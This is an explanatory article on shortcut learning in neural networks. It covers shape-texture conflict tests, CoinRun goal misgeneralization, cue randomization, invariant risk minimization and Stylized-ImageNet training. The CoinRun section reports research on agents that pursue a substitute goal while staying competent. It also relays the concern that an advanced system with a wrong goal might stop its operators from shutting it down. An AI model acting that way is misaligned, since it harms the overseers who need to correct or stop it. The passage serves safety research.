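# Diversifying training data to remove a network's reliance on a cue that a conflict test has exposed

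## Correlated cues and the tests that set them in conflict

A neural network is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training tunes these weights on examples until the program's outputs match the ones its designers want. Even then, the network may rely on a property of the input that merely accompanied the important one in the training examples, and this can't be detected from its outputs as long as the two properties occur together.

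Two experiments are the usual examples of a conflict test. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a photograph of a tabby cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1% and the altered one "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. Its next guesses for the altered picture were a species of lemur and a black swan, although people still see a cat. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent (a network that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided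 the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

A cue is a property of the input, such as texture, shape or position, that a network can base its output on. The intended cue is the one the designer wants the network to use, here the cat's shape or the coin. A correlated cue occurs together with the intended one in training but can be separated from it later, as fur was from the cat's shape and the end of the level was from the coin.

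### Why training cannot separate cues that always occur together

To train an image classifier, the procedure repeatedly presents a labelled photograph, computes a number (the loss) that measures how far the network's output is from the label, and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The loss depends only on the network's output and the label. Suppose every cat in the training set has both the shape and the fur of a cat, and no other animal has either. A network that relies on shape and a network that relies on fur then give the same answers and have the same losses, so training never pushes one towards the other.

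Developers normally hold back part of their data to test the finished network, but if the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, the cues are correlated there too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gives a toy example in which the task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels. All three give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout. A simple three-layer network did very well on such pictures but fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other positions, which showed that it had learned to judge by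 position.

Since the data do not favour any one rule, the network's own make-up determines which one it learns. A model's inductive bias is the sum of the assumptions built into it, for instance through its architecture. In the toy example, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, the usual design for image recognition at the time) could not have learned the positional shortcut.

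Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured which cues networks prefer when all of them predict the label equally well. For example, three colours and three shapes combine into nine kinds of figure. The training set contains only three of the nine, with colour 1 always on shape 1, colour 2 on shape 2 and colour 3 on shape 3, so either cue gives the label without error. Testing on the other six combinations shows which cue a network has adopted. A network that uses only colour scores 100% over all nine combinations if colour defines the right answer, and 33.3% if shape does, because the two agree in three cases out of nine. When colour, shape, size and orientation were all equally predictive, networks of three quite different designs relied on colour by a wide margin, and the ranking of cues hardly changed over ten random starting points. Scimeca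 and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the cue. They argue that far more settings of the weights implement a rule with a short description than one with a long description, so training is more likely to arrive at the simpler rule.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on synthetic images in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly, and then measured how well a simple linear readout could recover each cue from the network's internal activity. One cue was always much easier to recover than the other. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which was also the order before training. The elephant-skinned cat suggests the opposite order for shape and texture. The preference evidently depends on how the images present each cue, and a readout of internal activity is also a different measure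 from the network's final answer.

The correlation need not be perfect. *Predictivity* is the share of examples in which a cue agrees with the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) takes both terms from earlier work and notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically. Hermann and Lampinen found cases in which an easy cue suppressed a harder but more predictive one. When a network sees a cue also seems to matter. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks that saw a highly predictive texture early in training did well on images where the cues matched but often failed where they conflicted. They handled conflicting cues better when the texture was just as visible but less predictive.

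Texture is both predictive and available in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, still performed well. Its five best guesses included the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for 70.0% of the photographs. When a network can classify this well from small patches of texture, training puts little pressure on it to learn the shapes of whole objects.

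### The shape-texture conflict test

To find out which of two correlated cues a trained network follows, one has to break the correlation. A conflict test does this by giving the network inputs on which the cues point to different answers and recording which answer it gives.

Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on black silhouettes and line drawings, which remove one cue altogether, and the networks recognised both much less well than people did. But such pictures look so unlike photographs that their strangeness alone could explain the failures. The group therefore wanted images that kept something like natural image statistics while containing conflicting cues. They made them by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and repaints it with the surface patterns of another.

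The group made the test images from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories (including cats, elephants, bicycles, bottles and clocks), and 48 texture images, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Man-made objects have no such obvious texture, so the group used, for example, a picture of many bottles side by side as the texture of a bottle. They kept only source images that all four networks under test recognised correctly, so if a network labelled a cat with elephant skin "elephant", it was not because it had failed to recognise the original cat.

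Each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category yielded five images, for a total of 1,280. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, because they contain no conflict, leaving 1,200.

Ten people took the test under neutral instructions. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (the paper's main text gives 300, but the trial durations in its appendix only add up with 200), followed by a burst of visual noise to cut short further processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions were to report the object they saw, and included the statement that "there is no right or wrong answer". Other groups of ten saw the same images under biased instructions. People told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the neutral group had, and people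 told to ignore shape and report the texture still leaned substantially towards shape.

The result of the test is a single number, the shape bias. It is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network sees the 1,200 conflict images and names the shape category for 180, the texture category for 420, and a third category for the other 600. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 420) = 0.30, or 30%. The calculation leaves out the other 600 answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the score for this and other features, but describes the test as still the de facto standard.

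People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 scored 17.2%, ResNet-50 22.1%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. All four favoured texture, though AlexNet, the oldest, did so only slightly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the icons people clicked to answer were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged undecided participants towards shape. That could account for some of the gap between people and networks, but it didn't affect the networks' scores, because the networks didn't use the icons.

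Later measurements still find that most networks have a much lower shape bias than people, but there are exceptions. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put the typical range for networks at 0.2 to 0.4, against about 0.90 for four-year-old children. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give 0.60 for a large model trained on images paired with text. They also discuss Imagen, an image generator that reached 0.99 when other researchers used it as a classifier. They argue that much of this result comes from a step that shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine texture before the network can use it.

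### The CoinRun test and goal misgeneralization

A reinforcement learning agent learns from occasional rewards rather than labels. Training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. A program generates the levels, and Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 of them, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes.

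Those levels varied in almost everything, but the coin always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward in every training level, just as classifying by shape and classifying by fur gave the same loss on the imaginary set of cat photographs. The experimenters then tested the agent with the coin at a random spot it could reach. This is a conflict test, because the agent's route shows whether it follows the coin or heads for the end of the level.

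A maze from the same collection of games also shows the network's own preference deciding which cue it follows. The group rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes where it had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training had settled whether colour or shape defined the goal, and the experimenters note that choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted lines.

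The group distinguished goal misgeneralization from failures of capability. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the rewarded one. In CoinRun, such an agent misses the coin but still reaches the end of the level. Dying on the way or getting stuck is a failure of capability, and the group separately measured how often this happened on levels with the coin in its usual place.

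They also gave a more formal criterion, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows through the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the path if something that pursues a goal had produced it, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability under a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without any goal, averaged over many such rules. Goal misgeneralization requires that p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average and that the reward is low. In a small grid world, the calculated probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for a path towards the goal's old position and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. A path to the goal's true position also scored 0.9999, so only the reward condition can separate a wrong goal from the right one. *A Definition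 of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition semi-formal because it does not specify how low the reward has to be.

In practice, researchers have used more direct checks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also tests its agents on levels where the true goal and the suspected substitute do not conflict, and records how well they achieve the substitute goal on levels where the two do. If an agent performs well when the goals agree but collects the wrong thing when they conflict, a loss of capability alone does not explain its failure.

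Langosco and colleagues thought this distinction mattered for AI safety. An incompetent system causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They mention that a highly advanced system might prevent its operators from shutting it down. The games show that training an agent with a correct reward does not guarantee that it will pursue the intended goal. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the experiment to make this point. The evidence comes only from small agents in arcade games, however, and extending this result to advanced systems rests on argument.

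### The remedy and the question it raises

Once a conflict test has exposed a correlated cue, the usual remedy is cue randomization, in which the designer changes some or all of the training examples so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by replacing the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. When both groups repeated their conflict tests, the networks followed the exposed cue much less.

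A conflict test compares only two cues, so a network that stops following one after training on more diverse data may not have adopted the other, intended cue. In the shape-texture test, "shape" covers every contour that describes an object's form, including inner contours as well as the outline. A network that answers "cat" when shown a cat with elephant skin may therefore be responding to the arrangement of the whole animal, or just to an ear. "The end of the level" was also ambiguous in CoinRun, where it could mean the far right or the wall that stood there. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues ran another conflict test, with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

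Experiments by Scimeca and colleagues suggest that when one cue is removed, a network can often use another. When they randomised colour so that it no longer predicted the labels of their drawn figures, the networks favoured size over shape. In their photographs of faces, age, gender and ethnicity each predicted the label perfectly, and the networks answered correctly whenever the three agreed. But when the experimenters set the three cues against one another, none could account for that accuracy. They inferred that the networks were probably also using a cue the dataset did not label, which is harder to guard against.

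## What randomizing one cue does to the training signal

An invented set of photographs of cats and elephants contains three cues to the animal. Texture matches the label in every photograph. Each photograph also carries the watermark of one of two picture agencies. One agency sold mostly photographs of cats and the other mostly photographs of elephants, so the watermark alone gives the right answer 95% of the time. Shape, the intended cue, also matches the label in every photograph, but the learner has trouble extracting outlines and reads the shape correctly in only 90% of them.

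A network that classifies by texture makes no mistakes on this set. After a conflict test reveals the problem, the designer randomizes texture by giving each photograph cat fur or elephant skin with equal probability, without changing its label. Half of the cats now have elephant skin, and half of the elephants have cat fur.

Suppose the network multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability for each animal. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each example changes a cue's weight in proportion to the probability the network assigned to the wrong answer. The weight goes up if the cue pointed to the right animal and down if it pointed to the wrong one. In the original photographs, texture always pointed to the right animal, so every example raised its weight at least slightly.

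After the edit, the network still assigns a probability of 0.99 to "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin. Training on that example lowers the weight on texture by an amount proportional to 0.99, whereas training on a cat with fur raises it by an amount proportional to 0.01. The two kinds of example are equally common, so the weight falls until texture no longer affects the answer.

The errors on cats with elephant skin also increase the weights of the other two cues, watermark and shape, because both usually still indicate "cat" in these pictures. The calculation doesn't distinguish shape, the cue the designer wanted, from the watermark.

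### Editing a cue as a causal intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give a causal account of why such edits work. Their example is a collection of photographs of cows and camels. The country where someone took a picture influences both the animal in it and the landscape behind it, so the landscape predicts the animal although neither causes the other. An intervention sets one of these variables from outside and so cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. Here that would mean moving a cow to a desert, which is rarely practical. Ilse and colleagues argue that editing the pictures afterwards can have the same effect, under a condition they write as

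aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

The function f is the process that turns a scene into a picture, h_d is the set of features that depend on the setting, and h_y is the set that depend on the label. The term do(h_d) means setting h_d at random. The equation holds when editing the finished picture (aug) gives the same result as changing the scene and then photographing it. In the invented example, the edited picture should look like a photograph of a cat with the same outline that really had elephant skin.

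Texture fits this account less well than landscape does. A cat has fur because it is a cat, and Ilse and colleagues list texture, along with shape, among the features that the label causes. Repainting the fur therefore cuts a direct link from label to texture. The statistical effect is the same, since texture stops predicting the label, but the causal diagram does not show that texture is the wrong cue, so the designer has to decide that.

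To work as intended, the edit must not disrupt the cue the network is meant to use. Ilse and colleagues tested edits on a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With a selected set of colour changes, average accuracy on the style left out of training was 74.9%. When they applied every edit on their list, including rotations and flips, it fell to 58.8%. The labels remained correct, since a rotated horse is still a horse, but the group suggest that networks use the fact that animals and people are usually upright.

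An edit that changes the object itself does more damage. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) pasted water birds and land birds onto backgrounds that matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and added a watermark that matched the type 90% of the time. After Alavi randomized the background, the lowest accuracy for any combination of right and wrong cues was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped in a bird of the other type and kept the old label. In those pictures the bird contradicts the label, while the watermark usually matches it.

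The edit must also not introduce a new cue that predicts the label. If the designer repainted only the cats, any visible trace of repainting would identify a cat, and the network could learn that instead. It could also learn the new textures if cats received one range of them and elephants another. Both the replacement texture and the choice of which pictures to edit must therefore be independent of the label.

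Randomizing everything that varies can remove useful cues. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) worked with wildlife photographs from 243 fixed cameras. The arrangement of trees behind an animal doesn't help identify species at a new camera, but the habitat does, because species live in particular places. Wild African elephants, for example, do not live in Guatemala. The researchers cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds, using only cameras that had recorded the same species. This randomized the details of the background while roughly preserving the habitat. They call this kind of edit a targeted augmentation.

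On unseen cameras, the targeted edit raised the macro F1 score from 30.2 to 36.5, while pasting animals onto any background raised it to 34.7. Macro F1 combines missed and false detections and counts every species equally. A similar comparison on recordings of bird calls gave 27.8 without edits, 33.7 with backgrounds from all regions and 37.8 with backgrounds from the same region. In both cases, randomizing too much discarded useful information but was still better than not editing the data.

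### Why the learner can move to the watermark

Suppose the learner in the invented example uses only the most accurate cue. Before the edit, that cue is texture, which is right 100% of the time. Full randomization lowers texture's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. The watermark is still right 95% of the time and shape 90%, so the learner switches to the watermark.

The designer repeats the conflict test. If the editing software keeps the layout of the photograph that supplies the shape, it may also keep that photograph's watermark. The learner, which follows the watermark, then names the shape's animal in 95% of the pictures and the texture's animal in 5%, for a shape bias of 95%. This is a false pass, since the learner has not used shape. A learner that did use shape would score only 90%, because it misreads one shape in ten. If the designer put a random watermark on each test picture,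 the learner that follows the watermark would score 50% and the one that follows shape would score 90%. But the designer would have to suspect the watermark, which is an untested cue.

The remedy does work when there is no such cue. Ilse and colleagues tried it on coloured images of handwritten digits. They gave one label to the digits 0 to 4 and another to 5 to 9, and flipped a quarter of the labels, so that a network relying on the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one batch of training images and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training produced 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. Adding random changes of hue and small shifts in position raised test accuracy to 74.1%, close to the 75% maximum. Training accuracy fell to 72.1% because the network gave up a cue that was informative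 in the training data.

Real images contain more cues than this, and Ilse and colleagues concede that a designer usually cannot check whether an edit covers all the misleading ones. They tested partial coverage on artificial data with five misleading and five useful features, adding random noise to some of them during training. When the noise covered all five misleading features, a simple linear model did as well as one that had never seen them. When the noise also covered some useful features, the model still did better than without noise, as long as at least three misleading features were covered.

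### How many examples the designer has to change

So far the designer has edited every photograph. If only a fraction p of them get a random texture, texture is right in all the unedited photographs and in half of the edited ones:

accuracy of texture alone = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

The learner that uses the single best cue switches from texture to the watermark when texture's accuracy falls below the watermark's 95%. This happens when p, the share of photographs with randomized texture, exceeds 10%. At 5%, texture is still right 97.5% of the time, so the learner keeps using it. Randomizing texture alone never makes this learner use shape, because the watermark is still more accurate than shape. The designer would have to randomize texture in more than 20% of the photographs and the watermark in more than 11%, so that both fell below shape's 90%.

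A threshold of 10% is too high for most real networks, because they combine cues. For a simple classifier that weighs and adds cues, Alavi derives the weights that training reaches with unlimited data, assuming that the cues err independently of one another. A cue that is right with probability q has an influence equal to its log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). This is 2.94 for the watermark and 2.20 for shape, which add up to 5.14 when the two agree. When the designer randomizes texture in 2% of the photographs, its influence is 4.60, so the watermark and shape together outweigh it. They do so at any dose above about 1.2%.

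| Photographs with random texture (p) | Texture alone is right | Shape bias, learner with one cue | Shape bias, learner that combines cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 99% | 0% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 0% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 95% | 95% |

The shape-bias scores are again for test pictures that keep the watermark of the shape photograph. The combining learner scores 85.5% at intermediate doses because it answers by shape only when the watermark and its reading of the shape both indicate the same animal (0.95 × 0.90). If every test picture instead carried the watermark of the agency associated with its texture, this learner would always answer by texture, and its shape bias would be 0%. At full randomization, the watermark outweighs shape whenever the two disagree, so the combining learner also follows the watermark.

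By the same arithmetic, a designer does not always need to find every cue. Alavi shows that a network of this kind answers correctly, no matter which correlated cues mislead it, if the intended cue has more influence than all the unrandomized cues combined. If the watermark had been right only 80% of the time, its influence would have been 1.39, and the network would have followed shape without any further edit.

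Alavi's experiments with deep networks broadly agree. In one, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added cues (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating), each right 95% of the time. Without randomization, its accuracy was 0% in the worst combination of misleading cues. Randomizing all four cues raised this to 70.9%, near the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone, but randomizing all except the tint raised it to only about 20%. In the bird pictures, randomizing the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading. The background had been right in those pictures and had helped to outweigh the watermark.

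Small doses also work because the remaining errors make up most of the training loss. With p = 2%, texture indicates the wrong class in 1% of the photographs. A network that relies on texture alone minimizes its loss by being 99% confident in the class that texture indicates. Its loss is then 4.6 on each misleading photograph and 0.01 on each of the others, so the misleading 1% account for about 82% of the total. The network can reduce the loss on those photographs only by using another cue, which it can take time to learn. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) describes a toy experiment with a simple cue that was right in a fraction 1 − ν of cases and a more complex cue that gave the right answer in the rest. Accuracy tended to stall at 1 − ν before improving further.

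Experiments on language confirm that a small share of varied examples can be enough. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested versions of RoBERTa, a language model, on tasks where a grammatical cue and a superficial one both predicted the label, and added a few examples that separated the two cues. To adopt the grammatical cue reliably, the standard model needed such examples in only 0.1% of the data, while versions with less prior training needed about 1%. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour considerably.

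However, the network must be able to learn the intended cue. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The correlated cue was always the presence of the number 2, and the intended cue ranged from very easy (the number 1 occurs somewhere) to hard (two neighbouring numbers are equal). With the easy cue, the network learned the right rule even when the cues occurred together 10,000 times for each time the number 2 occurred alone. With the hard cue, it stopped relying on the number 2 when that number occurred alone as often as with the intended cue, but it generally did not use the intended cue correctly.

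When the new examples made up no more than about 1% of the training data, the network's errors in these experiments suggested that it was switching from one rule about the number 2 to another. Jha and colleagues suspect that at around this level it may also learn unintended cues, such as particular pairs of numbers. They warn that testing only the cue the new examples target is likely to overstate the improvement.

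They also found that the kind of example matters. Adding examples of the number 2 without the intended cue did not teach the network to recognise that cue when it appeared alone, if the training data contained almost no examples of the cue without the number 2. Swapping textures at random avoids this problem because it produces both images of cats without fur texture and images of other objects with it.

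Randomizing a cue in only some of the training examples leaves some of the old reliance in place. Texture is still right 99% of the time when p is 2%, so a learner that combines cues still benefits from using it. Alavi found that randomized cues kept some of their weight when only half of the training examples were edited. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in small two-layer networks, an easier misleading cue slows the learning of the intended one. In the paper's experiments, the networks retained the misleading cue even after learning the intended one.

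### How many environments it takes to expose every misleading cue

Designers can collect data from several environments, such as different cameras or hospitals, and look for cues whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them, instead of editing a cue they already know about. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method that applies this idea by searching for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

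In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many training environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs. In their model, the intended features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while d_e misleading features have a relation that varies between the E training environments. They proved that if E is greater than d_e, the best solution under IRM uses only the intended features. Otherwise, it relies on misleading features and makes fewer training errors than the ideal predictor. With 100 independent misleading features, IRM would therefore need at least 101 environments.

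The cat and elephant photographs show why. If the originals are one environment and the retextured copies are another, the average strengths of texture and watermark are (t, w) in the originals and (0, w) in the copies. IRM can reject texture because its relation to the label differs between the environments, but the watermark has strength w in both and looks as stable as shape. There are two environments and two misleading features, so E is not greater than d_e. A third environment in which the watermark had strength 0 would expose it. With more features, the stable-looking quantity may be a weighted mixture of several cues, each of which varies when taken separately.

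The theorem assumes that the features follow normal distributions, the input is a linear function of them, the data from each environment are unlimited, and the method knows which environment each example came from. The failure result also requires that no environment's pattern of misleading features is a weighted sum of the others'. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear inputs is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data, yet relies on misleading features in any environment sufficiently different from those in training.

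But this threshold applies to IRM and similar methods, and other methods may need fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) presents an algorithm whose required number of environments grows more slowly than the number of misleading features, though again for a linear model with rather special assumptions. A designer who knows the cues can also randomize many of them in the same pictures, without needing a separate environment for each.

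Gao and colleagues calculated how much randomizing misleading features helps a linear model trained in the ordinary way. Without randomization, a model trained on D cameras has extra error on new cameras of at least a constant times (1 − D/p_dom), where p_dom is the number of features that vary between cameras and D is smaller than p_dom. Their simulation had 505 such features, 500 of them misleading. With 50 cameras, the extra error would be at least 90% of that of a model that ignored all 505. Adding more pictures from the same cameras does not lower this bound. Randomizing the 500 misleading features leaves only five to learn, and the extra error then shrinks quickly as the number of cameras grows.

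This gain depends on knowing which features to randomize. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, also for a linear model, that no amount of data can separate the misleading features from the intended ones if the misleading features have the same relation to the label in every environment. In the invented example, the designer could add a million more retextured images of cats and elephants from the same two agencies, and the watermark would still predict the correct label in 95% of them.

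## Training on stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by randomizing the texture of all of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training photographs. A ring-tailed lemur, for example, keeps its outline and label, but brushwork replaces its fur. They also stylized ImageNet's validation photographs to measure accuracy on unseen stylized pictures.

### How the stylized images are made

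The styles came from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings on Kaggle. The group chose a painting at random for each photograph and could use the same painting more than once. The choice did not depend on the label, and every photograph was stylized, so neither the style nor the traces of repainting indicate the category. Each photograph received only one style, so the network was trained on the same stylized copy in every pass through the data.

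The group used adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a fast method of style transfer that works on the internal activity of an image network. Such a network turns a picture into feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a certain pattern occurs at each place. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, explain that the mean and standard deviation of these numbers effectively capture a picture's style. AdaIN therefore gives each feature map of the photograph the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the corresponding map of the painting:

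new value = σ_painting × (old value − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

Suppose a map of the photograph has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of 8 in the photograph's map then becomes 12. Both values are two standard deviations above their map's mean, so whatever stood out at that place in the photograph still stands out. The layout therefore survives while the surface changes. Another network then converts the altered maps back into a picture. A coefficient α sets the strength of the effect, and lower values mix in more of the photograph's original maps. Geirhos and colleagues used the full strength, α = 1.

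They had made the conflict images for the test with a different method, iterative style transfer, which adjusts a picture's pixels step by step. That method would have been far too slow for all of ImageNet, and they also wanted to use different methods for training and testing. Each method distorts pictures in its own way, so if AdaIN had produced both sets, a network could have done well on the test because it had become used to AdaIN's distortions.

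The precaution is only partial, since both methods are forms of style transfer. As a further check, the group made conflict images without style transfer, by filling the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. The network trained on stylized images again gave more shape answers than the ordinary network, but the group found these results much harder to interpret because such images separate shape from texture less clearly.

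### What changed in the retrained network

After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. In many of the 16 categories, its shape bias was almost as strong as people's. Retraining AlexNet and VGG-16 in the same way gave similar results.

The group also compared the top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50 with that of BagNets, the family of networks restricted to small patches of the picture. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which a network's five best guesses include the right category.

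| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylized images | Trained and tested on stylized images | Trained on stylized images, tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

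The ordinary ResNet-50 failed on most stylized images, but the one retrained on stylized images did slightly better on ordinary photographs than on stylized ones. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that features learned from stylized images carry over well to natural ones.

The networks' pretraining weakens this inference. The group started them all from weights learned on ordinary ImageNet because that gave better results than starting from scratch. The retrained ResNet-50 had therefore seen ordinary photographs before any stylized ones, and some of its 82.6% may come from that earlier training.

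The same detail makes the rise in shape bias more informative. A network trained only on stylized pictures would have had little chance to associate elephant skin with elephants, and so little reason to classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. This network had learned that association, and the retraining largely overrode it.

The BagNets show that stylization removed most of the useful local texture. A BagNet restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy on stylized images, even after training on them. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to combine information over long distances. But the BagNet with patches of 33 × 33 pixels reached 48.9%, and those patches are about a seventh as wide as the 224-pixel images. Small parts of objects evidently remain informative after stylization, so the accuracy figures alone do not show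 that ResNet-50 learned the shapes of whole objects.

### Mixing stylized images with photographs

Training on stylized images alone lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on photographs (the share for which its single best guess was right) from 76.13% to 60.18%. The group therefore tried two ways of training on both kinds of image. In joint training, they pooled photographs and stylized images into one set of twice the size. For a network they called Shape-ResNet, they followed joint training with fine-tuning, a further round of training at a lower learning rate, on photographs only.

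They also built an object detector on each network, which has to draw a box around every object as well as name it. They tested the detectors on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs for this task. The table gives detection scores as mAP50, a measure of average precision that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. The last column gives the error on damaged photographs, covered in the next part of this section.

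| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 | Pascal VOC (mAP50) | Mean corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 92.86% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized images | 60.18% | 82.62% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both jointly | 74.59% | 92.14% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both jointly, then photographs | 76.72% | 93.28% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Shape-ResNet was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network and clearly better at detection. Geirhos and colleagues thought a shape-based representation suits detection because bounding boxes enclose whole objects. Yet training on stylized images alone left the detection score unchanged, even though it had raised the shape bias to 81%. Detection improved only when the training set also included photographs, so shape bias alone does not explain the gain.

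Shape-ResNet also had much more training than the ordinary network, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the stylized images from that of the extra training. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) later doubled the training time of a larger network, ResNet-101, on ordinary photographs, but its accuracy did not improve. This makes extra training a less likely explanation for Shape-ResNet's accuracy, although their set-up was different.

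### Robustness to distortions absent from training

Geirhos and colleagues tested the networks on photographs they had distorted by adding noise, lowering the contrast, filtering out coarse or fine detail, and warping the pictures in several ways. The network trained on stylized images was a little less accurate than the ordinary network on clean pictures but more accurate under almost every distortion, and it came close to human performance. It had not seen any of these distortions in training. Members of the group had previously found that training on one kind of distortion generally did not protect a network against others, so it was unexpected that a single change to the training data helped with many of them.

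The exception was low-pass filtering, which blurs a picture by removing its fine detail. The network trained on stylized images did worse on blurred pictures than the ordinary network. The group suggested that the paintings may have given the training images too much fine detail (high-frequency signal), and that the network may have come to rely on sharp edges, which blurring removes.

A measurement by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, fits this account. They divided each network's accuracy on low-pass-filtered (blurred) photographs by its accuracy on the originals. Averaged over four filter strengths, the ratio was 0.63 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the one trained on stylized images. The ratio adjusts for the stylized-image network's lower accuracy on the originals, so that lower accuracy cannot fully explain its weakness on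 blurred photographs.

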